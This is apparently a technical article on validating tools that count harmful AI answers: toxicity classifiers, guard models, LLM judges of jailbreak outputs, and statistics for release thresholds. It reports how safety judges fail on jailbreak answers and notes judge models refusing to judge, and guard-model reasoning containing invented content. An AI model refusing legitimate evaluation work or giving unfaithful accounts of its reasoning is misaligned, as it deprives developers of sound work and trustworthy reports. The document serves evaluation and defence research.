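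The new version may well have been better. A sentence about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, had scored 0.87 and now scored 0.01. The phrase "Are you developing an IoT product" went from 0.78 to 0.02. Several prompts whose scores rose contained plain obscenities that the older version had scored as mild. These are the most extreme changes, so they don't show what happened on average. But even a clear improvement in the classifier can mislead, because a lower count looks the same as an improvement in the model.

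Suppose a developer would release a model only if fewer than 10% of its continuations scored above 0.5. HELM, a public benchmark that then covered 37 language models, listed OpenAI's text-curie-001 at 10.7%, so the model would fail. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same continuations in April 2023, the result was 9.0%, so it would pass.

In the ranking, which lists the least toxic model first, text-curie-001 moved from 35th to 23rd. Another OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, stayed at 10.1%, so it went from looking less toxic than text-curie-001 to looking more toxic. HELM had scored its models on different dates and kept the old scores, so its table mixed results from different versions of Perspective. Only 13 models' values changed, but 24 models changed rank, and the benchmark was about six months old.

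The developer could lower the threshold until 21,744 prompts exceeded it again. That would restore the old count, but some of the flagged prompts would be different, and there's no reason to think the old count was right.

It would be better to have people label a sample of the texts on which the two versions disagree. Where the versions agree, they are both right or both wrong, so those texts can't affect which version makes fewer errors. The disagreements were only about a tenth of all prompts. Labeling the sample shows which version makes fewer errors, but not how often either one misses toxic texts, because the sample leaves out any that both missed. To keep using the 10% limit, the developer would need a new test against reference labels that covers both kinds of text.

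Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that benchmark maintainers keep a control set of texts and rescore it whenever they add a model. If the control set's results have changed, they should rescore all the earlier models too. This is the same precaution as EPRI's drill-bit check. Rescoring the earlier models requires keeping their texts.

### The end of the service

Perspective's last day of service will be December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw handled requests for access or larger quotas only until February 2026. It offers no direct help with migration and says only that various tools inspired by Perspective are available. It attributes the withdrawal to its own changing mission and to lower demand for a standalone tool now that AI has advanced.

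According to the summary on the page for Discourse's *Google Perspective API* plugin, staff at the forum software company recommend moving to general language models through another of its plugins. That may suit a forum that needs to catch rude posts, but a researcher can't use a replacement tool to get a new result comparable with one from 2022.

Hartmann and colleagues advise researchers to archive Perspective's scores before the shutdown, along with the date, the threshold and, where known, the version. They have released scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets as a historical reference. Researchers can use these to compare a new classifier with Perspective on old texts, but after December nobody will be able to score a new model's answers with Perspective.

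Their review also lists faults that a qualification might have found early. Perspective read only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit that Jigsaw's documentation did not mention. This hardly matters for a 20-token continuation, but in a modern answer several pages long, Perspective would not score any abuse after the first paragraph. One abusive Hindi word scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97. On tweets by members of the US Congress, no threshold gave good agreement with human judgements of incivility.

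Hartmann and colleagues caution against concluding that Perspective was worse than its competitors. Jigsaw published more about its tool than most suppliers do, including an early finding that harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. Outsiders know much less about the faults of closed commercial tools.

### Guard models

The main alternative today is a guard model, a language model further trained to label text as safe or unsafe. Several developers offer guard models for download. They are designed for conversations with AI systems, so they are closer to what release testing requires than a filter for newspaper comments is. But a developer may still need a guard model to apply a policy that the model's makers never tested.

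Meta's Llama Guard is one of the older guard model families. Llama Guard 3 covers 14 predefined policies. It gives a safety label and then a category, with no explanation, according to *GSPR* (2025), which introduced a rival guard model. *GSPR* also describes Google's ShieldGemma as trained on six risk categories. *AprielGuard* (2025), which presents another rival, describes Llama Guard 4 as able to read images as well as text.

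Reports differ on whether a user can give Llama Guard and ShieldGemma a new policy. Hartmann and colleagues write that both accept a policy as part of the prompt, while Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *SafePyramid*, class them as models with fixed categories. Both descriptions could be fair, since a model may accept a new policy and still label text largely by the categories it learned in training. A team can test this by changing the policy and checking whether the labels change correctly.

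OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025 in two sizes, 120b and 20b. The user supplies a written policy with each text, and the model returns a verdict and its reasoning. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), an ordinary classifier never sees the policy but infers the policy's boundaries from thousands of labelled examples, so changing the policy means retraining the classifier. Because gpt-oss-safeguard has no default policy, *AprielGuard* had to supply its own to test the model, and its result depends on that policy as well as on the model.

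The model's reasoning helps people work out why a verdict was wrong, but it is weak evidence that a verdict is right. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) warns that the reasoning can contain invented content, including language that doesn't reflect the policy the model was given.

OpenAI also reports accuracy from an internal test in which the model received several policies at once and had to label each text correctly under all of them. The larger version succeeded on 46.3% of texts and the smaller on 43.6%, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5 in its thinking mode. These scores depend heavily on how many policies came with each text, which OpenAI doesn't say. With ten policies and independent errors, a model that was right 92.6% of the time on each policy would get about 46% of texts entirely right.

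On two public sets of labelled texts, OpenAI reports F1 scores, which combine precision with the share of harmful texts caught. The larger model scored 82.9% on a moderation set from 2022 and 79.3% on ToxicChat, a set of messages from chatbot users. An F1 score does not fix the miss rate. If $P$ is precision and $R$ is the share of harmful texts caught, then

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Two very different tools for a release test can both score 82.9%. One catches every harmful text, but about 29% of its flags are wrong. The other raises no false alarms but misses about 29% of the harmful texts.

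OpenAI adds that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better than gpt-oss-safeguard. The report also has results in 14 languages, but they come from exam questions in a chat, and OpenAI says they don't directly assess classification. *AprielGuard* describes one family of guard models, apparently Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, as supporting up to 119 languages and dialects. That doesn't establish the miss rate in any one of them, and Perspective's Hindi example shows how far two languages can differ.

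### Tests on unfamiliar policies

Zhang and colleagues, at ByteDance and the University of Melbourne, tested how well models apply policies they haven't seen. Their benchmark has 1,000 conversations, each with three policies of increasing difficulty. The first has about 16 separate rules. The second adds exceptions and conditions, so that one rule can cancel or tighten another. The third expresses similar rules in invented terms that the policy defines. A model must name every rule that the conversation breaks and no others.

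They tried two ways of asking. The model either read the whole policy at once or judged one rule at a time, with the relevant parts of the policy already picked out for it. The table gives the share of conversations with a completely correct answer:

| Model and method | Separate rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
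| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |

When rules depended on each other, judging one rule at a time took the guard model from almost useless to fairly close to GPT-5.5. A team with a long policy could do this, but it would have to work out which exceptions belong to which rule and run the model dozens of times per conversation. Other guard models did worse even when judging one rule at a time. FlexGuard got 26.7% of conversations right and DynaGuard got 6.5%.

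These percentages understate how well the models would do in many safety roles. A release test may only need to establish whether an answer is harmful, and a model that finds five of six broken rules would still flag it. The reference labels also limit the score. Three language models set them by majority vote, and human experts who checked a random sample agreed more than 90% of the time. If one label in 100 were wrong, about 15% of conversations with 16 rules would contain at least one error, and even a perfect guard model would be marked wrong on those.

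The benchmark is lenient in that its scores leave out cases in which a model refused to answer, which was 7.9% for GPT-5.5 reading whole policies and 0.5% for the larger gpt-oss-safeguard. A release test would have to count those as unread answers. The average conversation also breaks five or more rules, so the results are little help in estimating how often a guard model would flag a harmless one.

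Results for one version of a guard model do not carry over to the next. *Poly-Guard* (2025) scores several versions of Llama Guard rule by rule, and the scores vary widely between versions and between rules.

### Renting a classifier or keeping a copy

OpenAI's hosted moderation service is free and easy to adopt, as Perspective was. Hartmann and colleagues point out that users reach it through a name ending in "latest", and the model behind that name may change. A team that moves its measurements there would again depend on a supplier's decisions about when to update or withdraw the service.

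The team can keep the exact file of a downloaded guard model indefinitely. It can then rescore old answers, run old and new versions side by side, and let an outside institute repeat the test. As with a judge's prompt, the team also has to keep the policy text, settings and threshold fixed. This is easy to overlook with gpt-oss-safeguard, because changing the policy takes a minute and leaves the model file unchanged.

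A frozen copy can also become less accurate, as people invent new slurs and coded expressions and new AI models write in new ways. Suppose a guard model misses 10% of harmful texts of the familiar kind and 60% of those in a new coded style. If the new style grows from nothing to a fifth of all harmful texts, the miss rate doubles to 20% ($0.8 \times 10\% + 0.2 \times 60\%$). The fixed control set would still show 10%, because it contains only the familiar kind.

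A control set is the right check for a hosted service that may change without notice, but it can't show that a frozen model has become less accurate on newer texts. To detect that, people have to label a sample of recent texts from time to time, including some that the guard model passed as safe.

This work costs money, though Jigsaw did some of it for free when it retrained Perspective to keep up with changing language. Hartmann and colleagues want research bodies to share the cost of a replacement, with published versions and separate results for each language, but they acknowledge that there is no lasting way to fund one yet. Until there is, a team that keeps its own copy has to pay for its own labelling.

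## General-purpose language models as judges of harmful answers

Developers train a guard model to label text, but they only need to write a prompt to have a general-purpose model do it. They can then adapt the general-purpose model to a new task by changing the prompt, without further training. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (Biskupski and Kleber, 2026) defines a judge as one model combined with one prompt, so changing either gives a different judge.

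### From answer to verdict

For each of the 1,000 answers in the opening example, the labelling tool would work roughly like this:

1. A program inserts the user's request and the tested model's answer into a template. The template also contains the task, a harm policy, the permitted verdicts and the required output format.
2. The judge model reads the whole text and writes a short explanation and a verdict, such as "harmful" or "not_harmful". It often does so in JSON, a simple format in which each piece of information has a named field.
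3. The program finds the verdict field, converts the word to 1 or 0 and adds it to the count.

The policy usually lists categories of harm and, within each, what is serious enough to count. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, used one in which statistics about self-harm and resources for victims are safe, while most other content about it is unsafe. They treat judging as two steps. The judge works out what a text $x$ contains, $h(x)$, and then applies the policy $s$ to it, so the verdict is

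$$f(x \mid s) = g(h(x), s).$$

A judge can go wrong in the first step because it doesn't know a slang word for a drug, or in the second because it knows the word but ignores the policy's rule on drugs. The count doesn't distinguish between these two errors.

The program can also fail to get a verdict. Biskupski and Kleber found that Llama 3.3 70B sometimes refused to judge harmful content. They also had to drop OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini because content filters blocked too many of the inputs. Some models returned a third verdict when the prompt allowed only two. These models are old, and newer ones probably make fewer such mistakes.

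How a team accounts for unusable verdicts matters more. Alloula and colleagues left them out of their scores, but accepted only test runs in which less than 2% of verdicts were unusable. That limit is sensible for comparing judges. In a release test, however, it could still leave out a large share of the harmful answers. If a test had 1,000 answers, 100 of them harmful, 2% would be 20 answers. If the judge gave no usable verdict on the 20 worst, a fifth of the harmful answers would be missing from the score.

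### Validation by agreement

Developers usually validate a judge by having people label a sample, running the judge on the same sample and reporting how often the two agree. Biskupski and Kleber did this for 37 general-purpose models and five types of prompt, using eight small datasets on subjects such as illegal activity, malicious code and damage to a brand's reputation. They dropped models that couldn't follow the format or did poorly on a first test, which left 12.

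The best combination was GPT-4o with instructions to reason step by step, which reached an F1 score of 0.96. All 12 models gave the same verdict at least 95.5% of the time over five runs. Asking a model to review its own verdict mostly made the results worse.

This is a useful screen for models that can do the job at all. It is much weaker evidence that a model is fit for a safety role, because there were only 534 entries and one person labelled them all, so it is unknown how often a second person would have agreed. Only 34 entries concerned jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model past its safety training. Even a judge that got all 34 right could plausibly have a true error rate of 8% on jailbreaks.

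### Judges in adversarial tests

Many release tests are about jailbreaks. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), Leo Schwinn and colleagues checked judges on the answers that jailbreaks produce. They took 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set, and used five kinds of attack on four open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The judge model StrongREJECT screened the answers, and people labelled only those it flagged.

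The labellers rated each answer from 1, a clear refusal, to 5, full compliance. Answers rated 3 or more counted as harmful, including those that gave partial help with heavy caveats. It didn't matter whether the instructions in the answer would work. The researchers labelled 2,370 answers themselves and hired people to label another 4,272, which makes 6,642, though their introduction gives 6,442. They reviewed 90 of the hired labellers' assignments and agreed with 95% of them.

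The study then tested four other judges on these answers: Aegis-Guard, HarmBench's own classifier, JailJudge and Llama Guard 3. All four are models trained specifically for safety work, so the results are direct evidence about specialised judges but only indirect evidence about a general model with a page of instructions.

For the main comparison, Schwinn and colleagues selected 2,746 answers, half harmful and half harmless for each pairing of attack and model, so random guessing would score 50%. The judges' average accuracy was 57% according to the paper's text and 53% according to a caption.

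Accuracy depended on which model wrote the answers and which attack was used. When testers made harmful requests without disguising them, the HarmBench classifier correctly judged 45% of the answers from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% of those from the larger Gemma model. Answers from smaller models were slightly harder to judge overall. An attack that made one model's answers hard to judge did not necessarily do the same for another's.

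Changing the threshold would not have made the judges reliable. On answers from Llama-3.1-8B, JailJudge scored a random harmful answer above a random harmless one between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the attack.

Accuracy also differed between kinds of harm, such as cybercrime, harassment and misinformation, and between individual requests. Keeping only the 41 requests on which judges were most accurate raised average accuracy to 70%. Schwinn and colleagues released these requests as a more reliable benchmark. It should give steadier comparisons between attacks, but a developer who used only this benchmark would learn little about harms that are hard to judge.

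Having several judges vote did not solve the problem either. On some requests the judges were almost unanimous and still wrong. One judge was right only 17% of the time on answers that all the others had misjudged. This is a common-cause failure, so adding a different model from another developer as a second judge may provide much less protection than expected.

### Why earlier validation looked better

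The judges' developers had reported high agreement with people. Schwinn and colleagues attribute the difference to three changes in the answers being judged. Attacks can distort a model's writing, each tested model has its own style, and some harms are subtler than others. Earlier validation used fixed sets of answers that didn't cover combinations of these changes.

Part of the difference also comes from whether one looks at all answers or only the flagged ones. Suppose testers collect 10,000 answers, of which 9,700 are refusals or nonsense that the judge correctly marks as harmless. It flags the other 300, but only 66 of those are harmful. The judge's labels match people's on 97.7% of all answers, yet 78% of its flags are wrong.

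That ratio is close to what the study found for StrongREJECT. People rated 1,437 of its flagged answers as harmful and 5,205 as harmless, so only about 22% of the flags were right. (The paper prints the two percentages the other way round, but it also says that ratings became rarer from 1 to 5, which fits the counts.)

The same selection makes the near-chance result less serious than it seems, because StrongREJECT had already flagged every answer in the comparison. A judge that always agreed with StrongREJECT would call all of them harmful and score exactly 50% on the balanced set, however well it recognised the refusals that the study left out. In the study, four judges could barely separate StrongREJECT's correct flags from its false alarms. They would probably do much better on all the answers from an adversarial test, most of which are easy to judge. The study also doesn't measure how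 many harmful answers StrongREJECT missed, because nobody labelled the ones it passed.

Still, the flagged answers are the ones counted in a reported attack success rate, so poor performance on them matters a great deal for that figure.

### Correcting the attack success rate

Testers usually count an attack as successful on a request if the judge flags at least one answer. Schwinn and colleagues correct the resulting success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision for that attack, which is the share of its flags that are correct. Suppose the judge flags answers to 80 of 100 requests under one attack, with 20% of its flags correct, and answers to 50 of 100 under another, with 60% correct. The corrected rates are 16% and 30%, which reverses the ranking. In one of their comparisons, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest rate after correction.

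That attack made a very large number of attempts, so false alarms could add up as they do over the 25 continuations in *RealToxicityPrompts*. Even with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, a judge would flag about ten of 10,000 harmless answers.

The correction is rough. It treats each successful request as if it rested on a single flag. With $N$ flags, precision $P$ and independent errors, the chance that at least one flag is right is

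$$1 - (1-P)^N.$$

At a precision of 22%, the chance that at least one flagged answer is actually harmful is 22% with one flag and about 95% with twelve. The judge's errors on answers to the same request are unlikely to be independent, so the real chance with twelve flags is probably lower, but the researchers' advice to collect several flagged answers before declaring success is sound. Their correction can only lower the rate, because it ignores harmful answers that the judge missed. Correcting for both kinds of error also requires the miss rate.

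### Other harms and other languages

An AI system can do harm with bad financial or legal advice, as well as in more obvious areas such as violence and weapons. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) compared six general-purpose judges on both kinds of harm. It used 300 requests about advice in regulated fields or automated decisions and 56 about overt harms such as violence. GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers, and machine translation turned them into five more languages.

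There were no reference labels, so the researchers measured consistency instead: how far the judges agreed with each other, and how far each judge agreed with itself when the same answer was translated or paraphrased. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance. This is how far the judges agreed with each other in English:

| Question to the judge | Advice: raw agreement | Advice: alpha | Overt harms: raw agreement | Overt harms: alpha |
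|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the answer safe? | 74% | −0.04 | 92% | 0.60 |
| Does the model refuse? | 99.8% | 0.40 | 95% | 0.90 |
| Does it give warnings? | 82% | 0.13 | 81% | 0.52 |
| Does it consider cultural cues? | 85% | 0.19 | 54% | 0.03 |

The judges agreed on whether advice was safe three-quarters of the time, but this was no more than chance would predict, because most of them called nearly everything safe. The exception was Claude Haiku 4.5, which called most of the advice unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give it. Both that policy and its opposite are defensible, and the prompt didn't specify which to apply, so each judge in effect used its own.

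Agreement on overt harms was much better, but GPT-4o-mini mostly refused those requests or gave standard disclaimers, so the judges mainly had to recognise refusals. We can infer little from their agreement about how they would judge a violent answer.

Judges agreed less on the safety of answers about overt harms in Hindi (0.48) and Telugu (0.42) than in English (0.60), although faults in the translations may have contributed. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated one Hindi answer unsafe because it lacked a warning, but rated the English original safe even though it lacked one too. Safety ratings also varied across paraphrases of the same advice, with the alpha for a judge's agreement with itself ranging from 0.08 to 0.65 across judges.

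When two judges contradict each other under the same policy, one must be wrong, but it takes reference labels to tell which. *Who Judges the Judges?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests seven judges against labels for 37,660 Chinese answers. On the adversarial part, no judge both caught the most unsafe answers and raised the fewest false alarms. All seven caught a smaller share of unsafe answers when the requests were reworded in either of two ways. The labels came first from agreement among several models, and three experts audited samples, so the labels may favour judges that resemble those models.

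### Repeatable and wrong

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 models, which were asked to pick the better of two answers, not to recognise harm. One small model, Qwen 3 8B, was almost perfectly repeatable, with a reliability of 0.992 over repeated runs. But it also favoured one position, and the first answer's share of wins was 19 percentage points away from the expected 50%. A judge that reads one answer at a time can't have this bias, but its repeatability is no better evidence that its judgments are correct.

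They also found that 85% raw agreement on one benchmark corresponded to a kappa of only about 0.48, and they attribute the gap to chance. Chance explains only part of it, because with their baseline of one in three, 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78. The rest probably comes from ties, which their raw figure excludes. Their advice to report a chance-corrected figure still holds.

Rankings didn't carry over between tasks, which is a more useful result for choosing a judge. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on a benchmark of human preferences and twentieth on one of factual correctness. A good result on either would be weak support for using the model to count harmful answers.

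### Does the judge follow the written policy?

A developer who writes a policy into a judge's instructions assumes that the judge will apply it. Alloula and colleagues tested this assumption on 13 judges (ten general models and three guard models) by changing the policy and checking whether the verdicts changed. They mostly used user requests but report similar results for answers.

Under one altered policy, any mention of self-harm counted as safe and any mention of sexual content counted as unsafe. Under another, every mention of a listed subject counted as unsafe, even a question about where to find help. On the multilingual set, more than 15% of verdicts should have changed, but on average only about 5% did. Leaving the policy out made almost no difference to accuracy measured against the original policy.

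The judges could follow instructions in general. When instructed to treat only ball sports as unsafe, most got every case right. But the Claude models and Cohere's small Tiny Aya got between 15% and 45% of cases wrong when the material was dangerous in the ordinary sense but had nothing to do with sport. Two of the guard models, Llama Guard and Nemotron, also did poorly.

When the prompt renamed the verdicts class 1 and class 2 and didn't mention safety, the judges changed more than twice as many verdicts in response to the altered policies, and their accuracy improved. A team can try this in a few minutes, but it then has a new judge to validate.

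The altered policies were deliberately extreme, and a model that won't call self-harm content safe may be doing what its makers intended. A developer's real policy will usually be closer to what the model learned in training, so a high agreement score can't show whether the judge used the policy at all. The judge is most likely to err where the developer's policy differs from the usual one.

### When the experts disagree

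This leads to a dispute about what agreement can prove. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, hold that a model may replace human labellers if it does about as well as one of them would. There is often no certain truth to compare it with, they argue, and the realistic alternative to a judge is another fallible person. They also point out that nobody has established what score is good enough. Their test supplies a rule:

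1. At least three people label the same 50 to 100 randomly chosen answers.
2. The tester sets one person aside and checks, for each answer, how well that person's label matches the others' and how well the judge's does.
3. The tester calculates $\rho_f$, the share of answers on which the judge matches the others at least as well as the person does, and $\rho_h$, the share on which the person does at least as well as the judge. Ties count towards both.
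4. The judge beats that person if $\rho_f$ is significantly greater than $\rho_h - \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is an allowance for the judge's lower cost.
5. The tester repeats this for each person, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it beats at least half of them.

The standard therefore depends on the difficulty of the task, which seems fair, since it would be odd to demand 95% agreement from a judge when two experts agree 80% of the time. At least one model passed on nine of the ten datasets tested. *AltRA-Test* (2026) introduces a variant that works when different people have labelled different answers. About 100 items were often enough for this variant, and models passed in roughly half of the real cases.

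The basic test treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, which is a problem when harm is rare. Suppose three experts all flag the same 4 answers in 100, and each also flags 5 that nobody else does. A program that labels everything harmless loses to each expert on the 4 shared answers and wins on the 5 that only that expert flagged. With an allowance of 0.1, the program passes even though it missed every answer the experts agreed was harmful. Calderon and colleagues offer a modified version for unbalanced labels, which a safety test would need.

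Others counter that a judge can agree with people and still measure the wrong thing. Alloula and colleagues warn that when evaluators choose a judge by agreement alone, its written instructions can give "a false sense of security".

Consider 100 answers giving financial advice. Experts A and B think that sound advice is harmless. Expert C thinks that any personal advice without a warning is harmful. Two judges each side with one of these views:

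| Answers | Experts A and B | Expert C | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 sound, with a warning | Harmless | Harmless | Harmless | Harmless |
| 10 plainly harmful | Harmful | Harmful | Harmful | Harmful |
| 30 sound, without a warning | Harmless | Harmful | Harmless | Harmful |

Both judges pass the alternative annotator test. Judge 1 ties with A and B on every answer and beats C on the last 30. Judge 2 ties with C. It also ties with A, because when A is left out, the remaining experts are split on the last 30 answers and either label matches one of them. It ties with B for the same reason. Any positive allowance turns these ties into wins. The average of $\rho_f$, which Calderon and colleagues recommend for ranking judges, is 1, the maximum, for both.

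Yet the two judges contradict each other on 30 answers. If the developer's policy requires a warning, Judge 1 misses 30 of 40 harmful answers, or 75%. If it doesn't, Judge 2 wrongly flags 30 of 90 harmless ones. The test correctly shows that neither judge differs from the experts more than the experts differ from each other, but it doesn't show which policy is right. Modified versions of the test allow comparing the judges with expert C alone, but someone would have to choose a policy first.

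The critics can't infer the right policy from the labels either, but they offer a way to test whether a judge will apply the policy once somebody has chosen it. The developer can run the judge once with a rule that requires warnings and once with a rule that doesn't. Thirty verdicts should change between the two runs, but only about ten would at the rate Alloula and colleagues observed.

Their method helps less if all three experts accept the rule but disagree on whether "results may vary" counts as a warning, because changing the policy won't show who is right. The comparison with human disagreement is then about the best evidence available. The developer can also keep the uncertain answers separate, as Yang and colleagues do with a third label, "disputed". If the 30 answers in the example stayed disputed, the developer would report between 10 and 40 harmful answers in 100. With a release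 limit of 20, the decision would depend on how the developer treats the disputed answers, so the developer has to set the rule for them before the test.

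## Setting an acceptance threshold and testing against it

A developer who has settled what counts as harmful still has to decide how many errors to tolerate in a judge, and then show that the judge makes no more than that. *SARSteer* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) has a validation table that is useful for working through both steps. The paper tests a way to make audio-language models, which take spoken questions and answer in text, refuse harmful requests. The researchers counted harmful answers using a small language model that others had trained for safety judging. People then labelled 500 of the answers without knowing which model had written each one, whether the defence was on, or what the judge had decided.

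### One validation table

| | Judge: harmful | Judge: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: harmful | 183 | 3 | 186 |
| People: harmless | 43 | 271 | 314 |
| Total | 226 | 274 | 500 |

Lin and colleagues give the false negative rate as 3 in 500, or 0.6%, but only the 186 harmful answers could be missed, so the miss rate is 3 in 186, or 1.6%. The judge wrongly flagged 43 of the 314 harmless answers, a false-alarm rate of 13.7%. The paper also reports 90.8% agreement and a kappa of 0.811, but neither figure shows that the false-alarm rate is more than eight times the miss rate.

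Both rates are estimates from a sample, so each needs a confidence interval, a range of true rates reasonably compatible with the result. For the miss rate, the exact (Clopper-Pearson) method sets the upper end at the true rate at which three or fewer misses would have a 2.5% chance, and the lower end at the rate at which three or more would have the same chance. The 95% interval runs from 0.3% to 4.6% for the miss rate and from 10.1% to 18.0% for the false-alarm rate, so the judge's true miss rate could be nearly three times the measured one.

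The intervals also assume that the 500 answers are typical. They came from five models, with and without the defence, plus some adversarial attacks. The judge flagged 45% of them, but on Figstep-audio, one of the paper's main tests, it flagged only about 24% on average across the same five models with and without the defence. If the sample contained extra flagged answers, reweighting the two columns to a flagged share of 24% would raise the miss rate to about 4% and lower the false-alarm rate to about 6%. The calculations below use the table's unadjusted figures.

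### How many harmful answers a test needs

Suppose the developer wants a miss rate below 1%. No sample can prove that, so testers usually ask for 95% confidence, meaning that a judge with a true miss rate of 1% or more has at most a 5% chance of passing the test.

If the judge misses each harmful answer with probability 1%, the chance that it catches all $n$ of them is $0.99^n$. The test needs this to be at most 0.05, which gives

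$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1,$$

so 299 harmful answers with no misses. If the developer allows one miss, the condition becomes

$$0.99^n + n(0.01)(0.99)^{n-1} \le 0.05,$$

and the smallest $n$ that satisfies it is 473. The same reasoning extends to two misses:

| Misses allowed | Harmful answers needed | Chance of passing if the true miss rate is 0.5% | Chance of passing if it is 0.1% |
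|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% | 97% |

The smallest test is also the most likely to reject a good tool. A judge whose miss rate is half the developer's limit would fail the 299-answer test almost 80% of the time. A team that expects its judge to perform only slightly better than the limit should plan for a much larger sample.

It also has to choose the row in advance. Suppose a team plans for 299 answers, finds one miss, and adds 174 more to reach 473. A judge with a true miss rate of 1% now has two chances to pass, which raises its probability of passing from 5% to 7.6%.

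Lin and colleagues' sample was too small to show that the judge met a maximum miss rate of 1%. It had 186 harmful answers, so even if the judge had missed none, the sample could only have shown, with 95% confidence, that the miss rate was below 1.6%.

These formulas don't include harmless answers. If a test on 10,000 answers, 50 of them harmful, produces no misses, it supports only a miss rate below 5.8%, the same as a test on the 50 harmful answers alone. The 9,950 harmless answers provide plenty of evidence, but only about false alarms. If a model gives harmful answers 1% of the time, testers who sample at random would have to read about 29,900 answers to find 299 harmful ones.

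Testers can find harmful answers faster by attacking the model or by using another model without safety training. Those answers need to resemble the ones the judge will evaluate in use, because Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that judges' reliability varies with the kind of harm. The answers also can't all be ones the judge has flagged.

The formulas assume that the judge's errors are independent. If testers collect ten answers to each of 30 requests, a judge that misunderstands one request may miss all ten. A common approximation divides the sample size by $1 + (k-1)\rho$, where $k$ is the number of answers per request and $\rho$ is the correlation between errors on the same request. With a correlation of 0.3, the 300 answers count as about 81 independent ones, and a test with no misses supports a claim that the miss rate is below 3.6%.

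Mistakes in the reference labels also limit the test. Suppose one in every 100 answers that the experts labelled harmful is harmless. A perfect judge would then appear to miss about three of 299, and would fail the no-miss test 95% of the time. The experts can recheck apparent misses, but if they recheck only those, they will correct the labelling errors that lower the judge's score and leave the ones that raise it. A fairer method is to mix the disputed answers with some undisputed ones and have the experts relabel them all without seeing the judge's verdicts.

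### Correcting a count for the judge's errors

Once a team has measured the two error rates, it can estimate the true share of harmful answers from the judge's count. Recall that at prevalence $p$, a judge with miss rate $m$ and false-alarm rate $f$ flags a share

$$q = p(1-m) + (1-p)f.$$

Subtracting $f$ from both sides gives $q - f = p(1-m-f)$, and so

$$p = \frac{q-f}{1-m-f}.$$

The numerator subtracts the share of answers that the judge would flag in a completely harmless set. The denominator is the rate at which the judge flags harmful answers minus the rate at which it flags harmless ones. The smaller this difference is, the more the correction magnifies errors in $q$ and $f$.

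For Lin and colleagues' own sample, where the judge flagged 45.2%, the formula returns 37.2%, which matches the 186 harmful answers that people found. Now suppose the judge flags 20% of a new model's answers. The estimate is $(0.200-0.137)/(1-0.016-0.137)$, or 7.4%. It depends heavily on the false-alarm rate:

| False-alarm rate on the new model | Estimated harmful share when 20% are flagged |
|---|---|
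| 18.0% (upper end of the interval) | 2.5% |
| 13.7% (as measured) | 7.4% |
| 10.1% (lower end of the interval) | 11.2% |
| 5.0% | 16.1% |

A developer with a limit of 10% would release the model in the first two rows and hold it back in the others, even though every row uses the same count from the same judge.

A false-alarm rate of 5% is quite plausible for another model. In all 43 false alarms, the tested model refused, then discussed the subject harmlessly by explaining the danger, describing how to prevent it, or suggesting a legal alternative. The judge flagged these responses because of their topic, and a model that refuses in one sentence would produce much less discussion of the topic to flag.

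The paper's other results show that the false-alarm rate does change. On AdvBench-audio, a set of 520 harmful requests converted to speech, the judge flagged only 0.58% of the answers from one defended model. Putting that into the formula with a false-alarm rate of 13.7% gives a harmful share of minus 15%. Apart from sampling error, a judge that is better than chance flags at least as large a share of answers as its false-alarm rate, so its false-alarm rate on those answers is very unlikely to have exceeded 2%. A negative estimate is a warning that the validation result does not apply to the answers being judged.

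Lin and colleagues conclude that their reported attack success rates are upper bounds, because the judge errs towards flagging. With the error rates in the table, the judge overcounts harmful answers on average when fewer than about 89% of answers are harmful. But "upper bound" is too strong for the AdvBench-audio result, because there were so few false alarms that even a few misses could outweigh them.

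### Testing a model against a limit

The corrected estimate of 7.4% is below the 10% limit, but that may be luck. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, describe a test that allows for this. It starts from the assumption that the model's true harmful share is at or above the limit $\alpha$, and certifies the model only if the data make that assumption implausible. The tester chooses how often to tolerate certifying an unsafe model, typically 5% of the time. The procedure has four steps:

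1. People label a small set of the model's answers, and the judge labels the same set. This gives estimates of $m$ and $f$.
2. The judge labels a much larger set of $n_J$ answers alone.
3. The tester converts the limit into the flagged share that the judge would report for a model exactly at the limit, $\alpha' = f + (1-m-f)\alpha$.
4. The tester subtracts a safety margin and certifies the model only if the flagged share in the large set is below the result.

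At the 5% level, the threshold in the last step is

$$c = \alpha' - 1.645\sqrt{\frac{\alpha'(1-\alpha')}{n_J} + \frac{\alpha^2 m(1-m)}{n_1} + \frac{(1-\alpha)^2 f(1-f)}{n_0}},$$

where $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the numbers of harmful and harmless answers in the human-labelled set. The terms under the root allow, in order, for chance in the large set, uncertainty about the miss rate and uncertainty about the false-alarm rate.

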